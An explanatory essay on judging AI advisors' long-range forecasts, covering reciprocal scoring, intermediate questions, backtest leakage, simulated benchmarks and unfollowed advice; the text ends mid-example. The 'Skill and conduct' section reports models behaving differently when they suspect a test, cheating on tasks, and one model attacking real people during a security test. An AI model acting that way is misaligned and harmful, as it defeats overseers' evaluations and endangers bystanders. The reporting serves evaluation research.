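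Later research supports parts of the ranking, such as placing a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people low on the list. Other parts look doubtful. The teams ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though the orders they studied were often less strict. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

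### When both groups make the same mistake

The teams also forecast total deaths without any new policy, and those forecasts could be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two groups can agree closely on which policies work best while both misjudge the number of deaths.

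The model above shows why reciprocal scoring doesn't prevent this. Suppose everyone's research overstates the true value by the same amount, b. All the answers are then too high by b, but they still agree, so nobody loses any of the prize. A forecaster who discovers the mistake has a reason to keep most of it. Her best report is

x − αb / (α + π).

If the prize matters to her nine times as much as the truth, she makes only a tenth of the correction.

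Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They argue that reciprocal scores should supplement real outcomes, and should be trusted only if they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict things that do resolve. They would pair every long-range question with a reciprocal one, and have teams test their explanations on short-range questions with real answers. They predict, but have not shown, that long-range accuracy will fade more slowly under reciprocal scoring because forecasters who get feedback within days will be more careful. Short-range checks would expose a mistake that already affects this year's answers, but not one that matters only after twenty years.

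Reciprocal scoring could give an AI advisor a score on long-range questions while people are still using it. An evaluator could ask the advisor to predict the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters and have the result within days. But an advisor with a more accurate forecast than the panel's would lose points for reporting it, and the score could never show that the advisor had surpassed the panel. A panel of other AI models would be cheaper, but might share the advisor's errors.

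### Intermediate questions

An intermediate question resolves soon and bears on one that resolves much later. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest arranging such questions in a tree. One of their invented examples starts with whether AI will be good at software engineering by 2030. If it is, the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year by 2045 is 45%; otherwise, the chance is 10%. The tree continues to the risk of a catastrophe by 2070. A tree that started with whether the Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series would be useless, because the chance of such growth is 15% either way.

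The "evidence ratio" measures a question's usefulness. It is the gap between forecasters' average answers on the two branches, divided by how much forecasters disagree within each branch. If the standard deviations in the first tree were 10 and 5 percentage points, the ratio would be 35 / 7.5, or 4.7. The ratio for the Red Sox question would be zero.

The ratio ignores how likely each branch is. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would change everyone's estimate of the risk of human extinction, but a question about whether one will happen will almost certainly resolve as no and leave that estimate where it was. When Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that might settle a disagreement about the risk of human extinction from AI, they therefore used value of information, meaning the expected reduction in uncertainty. They calculated it from experts' own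 estimates. Dai and colleagues explain that this measure accounts for both the size of a change in belief and its probability.

If p is the current probability of the long-range event, q the probability that the intermediate question resolves as yes, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities of the long-range event after a yes and a no, the value of information is

H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

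H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

Suppose the chance of a recession within two years is 20%, and investment in data centres has an even chance of falling in the next six months. If it falls, the chance of a recession rises to 35%, and if it doesn't, the chance drops to 5%. Finding out whether investment falls would provide an average of 0.112 bits of information about whether there will be a recession. Suppose also that a large bank has a 1% chance of collapsing, which would raise the chance of a recession to 90%. Finding out whether the bank collapses would provide an average of only 0.017 bits, because the bank will probably survive, and its survival would hardly change the forecast.

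A good record on intermediate questions tests only part of a long-range forecast. An advisor might correctly give an even chance that investment will fall, but badly misjudge how a fall would affect the economy. The record tests q, but p₁ and p₀ remain untested until the recession question resolves. AI systems may be weaker on this untested part. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The experts he spoke to thought AI had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

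### Can AI find good intermediate questions?

CruxBench, the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, tests whether language models can think of informative intermediate questions. It uses 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all of which had resolved by March 2026. For each one, eight models read up to ten news articles and proposed a question that should resolve within a given 30-day period. Another model then searched the news to find the answer and when it became known. Human checkers agreed with its findings in 92.6% of the cases they sampled.

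The researchers couldn't use the entropy formula directly, because they saw only the answer that occurred and not how the market would have reacted to the other one. They scored each question by the movement in the market price, from a 24-hour average before the answer, p, to a 24-hour average after it, p′:

p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p)).

In the recession example, this gives 0.088 bits if investment falls and 0.136 if it doesn't. The average is 0.112, the same as the value of information. The two match whenever market prices are right on average, so averaging over many questions estimates how informative a model's questions are.

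| Source of the question | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| Random moment in the period | 0.007 |
| Best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

A price move from 50% to about 57% scores 0.016 bits, and a move from 50% to about 55% scores 0.007, so the best model's questions coincided with only slightly more news than a random moment would. Three models beat the random baseline significantly, but the tests did not correct for the number of models, and the results for Gemini and GPT-5.4 would not be significant after such a correction. The hindsight figure is not a realistic target because nobody can foresee every surprise.

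The questions were still somewhat useful. Dai and colleagues gave three other models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions and asked them to forecast the original events. The models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's questions helped much less, perhaps because many were about announcements rather than actions.

Small differences in wording had large effects on scores. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market, and the first question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and the second question scored 0.002. A question can therefore score badly because its answer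 came a few days late, even though the delay would hardly matter to someone making a ten-year decision.

The market method also depends on prices that respond to news, and unrelated news may move a price at the same time. Most consequential long-range questions have no active market. For those, an evaluator has to rely on experts' estimates of p₁ and p₀, as Rosenberg and colleagues did, even though nobody can check them yet.

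### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

Intermediate questions would be most useful if the people who answered them best were also right about the distant future. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some evidence on whether they are. Its 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*) forecast outcomes ranging from the price of hydrogen to human extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

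The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were no more or less worried than the rest. Short-range accuracy therefore did not help determine which side to believe about the long-range risks.

A real link between accuracy and opinions about risk could have gone undetected. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. If half of the variation in measured accuracy were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14, which is within that range. The most and least accurate groups also differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not significant, so there was little difference in accuracy to compare with opinions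 about risk. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the more accurate people were right about risk.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Such methods do well on unlikely events that don't happen and quantities that move slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. An AI advisor that scores well on questions like these may have learned little more than to expect the recent past to continue, which would leave it poorly prepared for questions whose stakes come from the possibility of a sharp break.

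In Tetlock's early political forecasting tournaments, described in 2005, accuracy fell fastest among experts who explained events by one big theory and made five-year forecasts in their own field. Tetlock thought the long wait for results had freed these experts to follow their theories instead of the data, as he recounts with Karger and Atanasov.

Some decisions don't require accurate long-range forecasts. The same report cites economic models by Millner and Heyen in which policymakers replace long-range forecasts with short-range ones at an acceptable cost, as long as they can change course when new data arrive. An advisor's good five-year record is enough for a city that can raise its flood wall in stages, but not for a company that has only one chance to choose the site of a dam.

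### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters with excellent general records have repeatedly done badly on one consequential subject, the speed of AI progress. The table shows the probabilities that participants in the 2022 tournament gave to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
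| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters have continued to misjudge AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. Todd found that he had also underestimated progress. According to Alexander, the best AI forecasters make the same mistake as the best human forecasters. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous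 set of mathematics problems, that year, but AI has since solved one.

Alexander reports that some experts see nothing unusual in this, because good forecasters should sometimes be surprised and a single unexpected trend can make many forecasts wrong in the same direction. If the four outcomes in the table were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the outcomes had a common cause, so the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. For the experts, the same calculation gives a range of 0.2% to 8.6%. The superforecasters' result is still hard to explain as bad luck, unless the four outcomes attract attention only because they were surprising.

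An older comparison also supports the sceptics. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, reviewed a survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. It concluded that, overall, they had got the pace "just right". But they were not general forecasters, and the article came out before the forecasting misses of the last few years.

The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology,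 so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The two groups scored about the same over all 38 questions, so anyone choosing between them by overall score would have missed both differences.

A good record of predicting AI progress may not carry over to other subjects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that some people earned their reputations by predicting what AI would be able to do, while its future now depends more on politics, the economy and culture. One well-known set of predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was mostly right about the technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture. A government that wants advice on how AI will affect employment by 2035 should therefore look for a record on employment, even a short one, before relying on an advisor that was right about the technology.

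## Past and simulated high-stakes cases as a substitute record

An evaluator who can't wait twenty years for results can test an advisor on past decisions with known outcomes, or on simulated ones that a computer can run in minutes. Either source can supply hundreds of apparently high-stakes cases within days, while a firm might face only ten major decisions a year. However, the advisor may already know how the past cases ended, and the simulated ones have no real consequences.

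### Testing an advisor on the past

In a backtest, the evaluator picks a past date, gives the advisor only what people knew then, asks for a forecast, and scores it against what happened. For example, a bank regulator could give an advisor the accounts that 50 banks had published by June 2007 and ask how likely each bank was to fail within two years.

The test is fair only if the advisor has no information on which banks failed, which is hard to ensure with a model trained on much of the internet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answer can leak into a test, and later studies have measured some of them.

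### Leaks from training data

Telling a model to forget what happened after 2007 is not enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally linked to the question. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), the instructions fail because models can't reliably tell which of their beliefs come from after the specified date.

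The evaluator can instead use only events from after the model's training data ended, but this excludes nearly all of history, and developers publish only approximate cutoff dates. GPT-4o, for example, normally denied knowing of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November of that year, it correctly gave the date as 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit. The researchers suggest using only events from a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

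The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised an answer, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. Models legitimately know more about the period just after their training than about later periods, and in this check that advantage looks the same as leakage.

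Zhang and Stadie also give a simple model of how much leakage inflates a score. If w is the fraction of the distance to the true answer that leaked knowledge moves the forecast, then

improvement in Brier score = w(2 − w) × honest Brier score.

An advisor with no memory of the outcome that gave Lehman Brothers a 10% chance of collapsing in 2008 would score 0.81. If a faint memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, the advisor forecasts 55% and scores 0.20, gaining three-quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would bring. For a bank that had the same 10% risk and survived, the same memory improves the score by less than 0.01. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on outcomes that surprised people and received heavy coverage, which makes a backtest of famous disasters especially easy to inflate.

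An evaluator can estimate the inflation with a second model that can't have seen the answers. If the first model's Brier score worsens from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.18 after it, and the second model's worsens from 0.15 to 0.19 on the same questions, the passage of time explains 0.04 of the first model's change. The other 0.02 is leakage, so the first model's corrected pre-cutoff score is 0.14. This works only if time affects both models equally. If the second model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the leakage estimate will be too high.

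Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models and found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five models that had looked suspicious on the simple check showed no significant leakage at the dates tested, although the tests could have missed small leaks.

### Leaks from search results

Many AI forecasters search the web before answering, so backtests often restrict the search to pages from before a given date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date for 71% of the questions, and a page that revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

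The leaks came about in four ways:

- Website owners had updated old pages. A missile database from 2017 listed North Korean launches up to 2023.
- Old articles had new links beside them. A 2016 article appeared next to a headline about a launch in December 2023.
- Some pages carried the wrong date. One that was supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- An omission could reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a war by 2024 was unlikely.

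El Lahib and colleagues then gave the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions whose answers had leaked. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong leaks, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching on these questions came from the leaks. The same model had judged which pages leaked, so misreading a page could have affected both steps, but its ratings mostly agreed with human checkers' ratings.

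Even when a page contains no later information, its search ranking can reveal some. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching saved copies of the web from the time, though they didn't test this.

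### Leaks from the choice of cases

A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. An evaluator using that question in 2025 must already have known the answer was no, because she could not have turned 100 before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published backtest and at least 10% in another had this kind of flaw. They recommend using a question only if either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

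Questions written from old news reports have a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such set, simple classification programs got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

People remember the banks that collapsed and forget most of those that worried regulators and survived. A backtest of famous high-stakes cases therefore runs into the forecaster's dilemma, rewarding constant predictions of disaster. The regulator could avoid this by starting from a list drawn up at the time, such as every bank under special supervision in June 2007.

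### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers prevent leaks from training data by training models only on text from before a cutoff date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes several families of these models. TiMaGPT consists of twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. ChronoGPT, which *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. An evaluator could test the 2007 version with questions about the banks, because its training text predates the 2008 financial crisis.

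Other models go back much further. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of historical text. They also compiled 2,344 historical events to test the model's knowledge and check whether it included later information. Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text published before 1930. According to *Time Machine Experiments*, its developers avoided modern AI tools when converting scanned pages to text, because those tools can insert present-day facts.

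These models are poor substitutes for a modern advisor. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on how well they represent the years 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answer, but couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write an answer themselves. If Talkie predicted the bank failures of the 1930s, that would suggest that the writing of the time contained useful warnings, but it wouldn't show that a bank should trust Claude or ChatGPT with a similar question today.

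### Replaying a simulated world

A backtest covers only the one history that happened, so it can't show whether a bank that survived was safe or lucky. An evaluator can test this by running a simulation repeatedly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench-Sim asks language models about three simulated worlds. One is Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, explain the procedure:

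1. Five computer-controlled civilizations play for 60 turns, and the researchers save the game.
2. A program writes a report on each civilization's cities, army, treasury, technology and diplomatic relations, with a log of past events but no map.
3. The model reads the report and answers questions about later turns, such as whether one civilization will capture a city from another.
4. The researchers play on from the saved game 1,000 times, with different random numbers each time. The share of these replays in which an event happens is its true probability, q.

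If the model states p, its score is (p − q)². This is the expected Brier score without the part that even a perfect forecaster can't avoid.

Knowing q removes most of the luck from the score. If one advisor gives 2% to events that have a 2% chance and another gives them 10%, an evaluator who sees only the outcomes needs about 96 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 replays, the evaluator knows the true probability to within about one percentage point and can see the second advisor's error on a single question. Finding out whether that advisor usually makes this error still takes many questions. The Freeciv questions all come from eight games, so they may provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

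A researcher can also load an old Freeciv save, change exactly one thing and observe the effect, as Alexander points out. In the published benchmark, Lee and colleagues did the same with Starsim, an epidemic simulator. They ran four outbreaks, each among 5,000 simulated people, with and without a vaccination campaign on day 21 that reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. The models had to forecast how many people would be infected after day 20. All 23 models in the comparison beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. But without vaccination, only 7 of 24 beat a textbook epidemic equation that used the figures in the report.

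### How the 24 models did

The table compares the Freeciv results with those for Micropolis, the open-source version of the city-building game *SimCity*. The base rate is the average probability of similar events in the simulation's other worlds.

| | Freeciv | Micropolis |
|---|---|---|
| **True probability between 5% and 95%** | | |
| Questions | 750 | 983 |
| Models that beat always answering 50% | 0 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
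| Models that beat the base rate | 0 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| **True probability of 5% or less** | | |
| Questions | 300 | 940 |
| Average true probability | 2% | 1.5% |
| Models' average forecasts | 13% to 34% | 5% to 30% |
| Models that beat the base rate | 9 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The Freeciv forecasts had a correlation of 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. When the researchers revealed a later event in the game, the models usually changed their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

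These results probably understate what a good AI forecaster could do. Lee and colleagues mostly ran each model at its lowest reasoning setting, without the research programs that specialised forecasters rely on. The true probabilities also depend on everything in the saved game, including the map, which the models never saw, so even an ideal reader of the report would not get a perfect score.

Models' scores on ForecastBench-Sim had a correlation of 0.90 with their results on Metaculus's FutureEval but only 0.37 with those on ForecastBench, both of which test real forecasting. More capable models tend to do better on all such tests. After the researchers adjusted for general capability, the correlations fell to 0.59 and −0.25, and neither was clearly different from zero. It is therefore uncertain whether ForecastBench-Sim measures much forecasting skill beyond what a general ability test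 would measure.

In both settings, the models' upper estimates were too low. Outcomes should have exceeded these estimates no more than a quarter of the time, but they did so 56% of the time in Freeciv, at 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in historical data on US measles, at 20 weeks ahead. An advisor with this weakness would leave a hospital short of beds in a bad epidemic, so the simulation has at least revealed a problem worth checking for in real advice.

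### Choosing questions by their true probability

The rare-event results look worse than they should because the researchers sorted the questions by true probability, which the models couldn't see.

Suppose ten cities look identical in the reports. Nine have a 1% chance of a major fire, but the tenth has a hidden weakness that raises its chance to 41%. The average is 5%, so a forecaster who can't tell the cities apart should say 5% for each. If the evaluator keeps only questions with a true probability of 5% or less, the evaluator drops the tenth city, and the forecaster appears to have overstated every remaining risk fivefold.

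| Forecast for every city | Average error on the nine safer cities | Average error on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.0144 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.0160 |

The errors are averages of (p − q)². Saying 1% gives a lower error on the selected questions but a higher error overall, so a record built from the selected questions would favour advisors that dismiss rare dangers.

Something like this may have happened in Freeciv. The nine models that beat the base rate on rare events were the ones that generally gave the lowest probabilities, which made their forecasts worse on the other questions. Every model's forecasts were also too low on average for questions in the middle range, as expected from selection by true probability. The selection can't explain everything, though, because the base rate was scored on the same questions and still beat most of the models.

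Lee and colleagues chose the questions before drawing any outcomes, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. But true probability is still information about the future that the advisor can't see. An evaluator who wants a record on rare disasters can choose questions by something the advisor can see, such as the type of event, and keep all of them whatever their true probabilities.

### Skill and conduct

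Historical and simulated cases can test whether an advisor can handle complicated, serious-sounding problems, but not how it behaves when it believes the consequences are real. An advisor asked in 2026 about a bank that failed in 2008, or about a city in the strategy game Freeciv, has no reason to think anyone will lose money over its answer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Models can also recognise tests. Anthropic's own audit, cited in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a choice, in 43% of transcripts. A clean record on simulated crises may therefore show only how an advisor behaves when it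 suspects it is being tested.

Suspecting a test can change what a model does, but not always for the better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task fell from 34% to 7% when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This was only one task, and the author calls the work very tentative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A firm therefore can't correct a simulated record by assuming that a model will behave worse by a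 fixed amount in real use.

Bad conduct in a simulation is still a warning. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The investigators advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

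### Adding simulated results to a record

The simplest way to use simulated cases is to report them separately from real ones. A firm might state that its advisor made 2 errors on 10 real major decisions and 6 on 200 simulated ones. A board can then see that the advisor handles difficult problems well in tests, but that its record on real decisions is short and less encouraging.

If the firm needs a single figure, it can discount the simulated cases by partial pooling, with simulated questions in place of minor ones. If each simulated question counts as a twentieth of a real one, the 200 add the equivalent of 10 real questions and 0.3 errors, and the estimated error rate falls from 20% to 11.5%. But the firm would need to justify the figure of a twentieth with data from other advisors that have both real and simulated records, and few do. Any discount also lets an advisor that behaves well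 only in tests improve its record by taking more tests.

A more cautious firm could use simulations only to disqualify advisors. Suppose a competent, honest advisor passes a set of simulated crises 90% of the time and an incompetent one 30% of the time. An advisor that gives good advice only when it suspects a test might also pass 90% of the time. Failing is then a good reason to reject an advisor, but a pass doesn't help the firm tell the honest advisor from the one that recognises tests.

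Disqualification can also exclude good advisors. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model may fail because it has misunderstood what a test is for. Before rejecting an advisor, the firm should read the failed answers and repeat the test with a clearer description of the task. If the advisor then passes, the firm can keep it under consideration but still has to judge its conduct from real decisions.

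## Advice that was not followed

Even a record of real decisions has gaps, because when someone rejects an advisor's recommendation, nobody sees what it would have led to. A shop can try one paper supplier this month and another the next, but a company that was advised to build its factory in the south and built it in the north won't build a second one to check whether the advisor was right.

An evaluator can score ignored advice when the outcome doesn't depend on whether anyone followed it. For example, a river floods or doesn't regardless of what the town does, so an evaluator can score a flood forecast that the town ignored. But an evaluator can check a forecast of a contract's profits only if someone signs the contract.

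Suppose an advisor makes 20 major recommendations and the firm follows 12, of which one turns out to be wrong. The error rate on the followed recommendations is 8%, but the rate on all 20 could be anywhere from 5% to 45%, depending on how many of the eight rejected recommendations were wrong. Those eight are unlikely to be typical, because people tend to reject advice they disagree with. They may be the advisor's worst mistakes, or cases where it saw something the firm had missed.

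A missing outcome can also hide an omission in the forecast. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) considers a company deciding whether to install a software update. The company might choose differently if the forecast separated minor failures from major ones instead of combining them. If it keeps its old software, it can't tell whether the forecast for the update left out something important.

### Two explanations for one record

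A longer record doesn't always help. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, gives an example in which someone repeatedly chooses between a safe option that pays 2 and a risky project that pays 1 or 3. If the decision-maker is a firm and the amounts are in millions of dollars, its record might look like this:

- In a third of cases, the firm rejects the project and the advisor agrees.
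- In a third, the firm rejects a project that the advisor recommended.
- In a third, both favour the project, and 80% of these projects succeed.

If the advisor knows more than the firm, 80% of the projects it recommended and the firm rejected would have succeeded, and the firm should have followed the advice. If the firm knows more, only 40% would have succeeded, and it was right to refuse. The record is the same in both cases because they differ only in projects that nobody carried out.

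### A contest between decision-maker and advisor

In that example, both parties choose what they think is best. Babichenko's main results concern a contest in which both care only about appearing better informed. One of them knows everything the other knows, plus something that sometimes changes the best choice, and an observer tries to identify the better-informed one. In each round, the decision-maker picks an option, the advisor recommends one, and the observer sees the payoff of the option picked.

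A scoring test gives each round a score based on the choice, recommendation and payoff, then averages the scores over infinitely many rounds. The decision-maker wins if the average is positive and the advisor wins if it is negative. The observer decides in advance who wins a tie.

If the advisor and decision-maker choose at the same time, a scoring test can show which is better informed. With two options, the test adds the payoff when their choices match and subtracts it when they differ. The decision-maker therefore tries to match the advisor, and the advisor tries to avoid a match.

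Suppose both know that option A pays 9 and option B pays 1. If the decision-maker always chose A, the advisor would always recommend B, and she would lose 9 points a round. To protect herself, she has to choose A with a probability x that leaves the advisor nothing to gain from either recommendation:

9x = 1 − x, so x = 10%.

Finding the right mix requires knowing the payoffs. A better-informed advisor can exploit a decision-maker who gets the mix wrong. If the decision-maker is better informed, she can always at least tie, and this test counts ties in her favor. But she now picks the better option only a tenth of the time, and her average payoff is 1.8 instead of 9.

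Other scoring tests can do less damage, but only slightly less in the worst case. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee the decision-maker more than half of the payoff she could have achieved, and she could get half by tossing a coin.

The proof relies on very unequal payoffs. The safe option has a payoff of k, the risky one has a payoff of 1 or k³, and the limit approaches one half as k grows. If the best payoff were only 10% above the worst, even the worst choice would lose only about 9% of the best payoff.

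Babichenko assumes that every payoff lies between 1 and a fixed maximum. The maximum prevents a single round from dominating the average forever. The minimum keeps payoffs positive, because a negative payoff would reverse the reward for matching. An evaluator can make losses positive by adding a constant to every payoff, which keeps the best option the same but changes what counts as half of the total.

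These results also concern the long run, and there may never be enough grave decisions for them to apply. Babichenko gives a version of the test that ends after a fixed number of rounds. If a better-informed advisor can gain an average of 0.1 points per round, the proof requires 160,000 rounds to guarantee that the test will probably detect this. Fewer might be enough in practice, but a firm that makes ten major decisions a year will make only 500 in fifty years.

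### Who speaks first

People usually hear an AI advisor's recommendation before they decide, or ask it to review a decision they have already made. When one party chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test can identify the better-informed party in general, because the score can use the payoff of only one option per round, and which option is better depends on the payoffs of both. A firm could restore simultaneous choice by writing down its decision before it reads the advice, but then the advice couldn't improve the decision.

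There is an exception when the only choice is between a risky project and a safe payoff. If the advisor speaks first, Babichenko's test works as follows, with positive scores favouring the decision-maker and ties going to the advisor.

| Advisor's recommendation | Decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Either | Reject | 0 |
| Accept | Accept | Safe payoff minus project's payoff |
| Reject | Accept | Project's payoff minus safe payoff |

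A better-informed advisor can recommend the better option every time, so the decision-maker can't expect a positive score. She can expect one if she is better informed than the advisor and accepts projects only when she knows the advisor is wrong.

This gives her a reason to make bad decisions. Suppose the safe option pays $2 million and the advisor recommends a project that she knows will pay only $1 million. If she accepts it, she gets $1 million less but proves the advisor wrong. If the advisor correctly recommends a project that will pay $3 million, she does better in the test by rejecting it.

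If the decision-maker speaks first, no scoring test works even in this simple case. The advisor may know that the decision-maker was wrong to reject a project, but can't prove it because nobody will see the project's result. Babichenko also shows that with this order, no test with a stable outcome, whether or not it uses scores, can both identify the better-informed party and encourage the decision-maker to make the best decision every time. A firm that wants a record of its advisor's judgement should therefore write down each recommendation before it decides.

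Some of these limits disappear if the rules change. When both parties choose at the same time, the observer could run the contest only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good payoffs in the others. In the long run, this almost certainly identifies the better-informed party, with almost no loss. Another solution is to let the two take turns making decisions.

The easiest change is to ask both parties to forecast the payoff of the option that the decision-maker chooses. The better-informed party will have the smaller average squared error. An AI advisor can easily supply such forecasts, so a firm has little reason to judge it by its recommendations alone. But a manager and an AI advisor usually each know things the other doesn't, and possibly neither is better informed overall. Babichenko's model doesn't cover that case.

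### Why scoring only the chosen option invites misreporting

Scoring forecasts can reward bad advice if the advisor can influence which forecasts the evaluator scores. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that using the Brier score on the recommended option favours options that are easy to predict. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures nobody. An advisor that recommends the better treatment and honestly forecasts 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If it recommends the useless treatment and forecasts 0%, it gets a perfect score of 0.

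Groups of forecasters face a similar problem, which *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) traces to Robin Hanson's 1999 proposal for "decision markets". These have a separate prediction market for each option and cancel the bets on the options not chosen. Othman and Sandholm later showed that this design doesn't reward honesty.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire one of two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. A forecaster thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. The manager pays for improvements to the forecasts, but can check only the forecast for the developer she hires.

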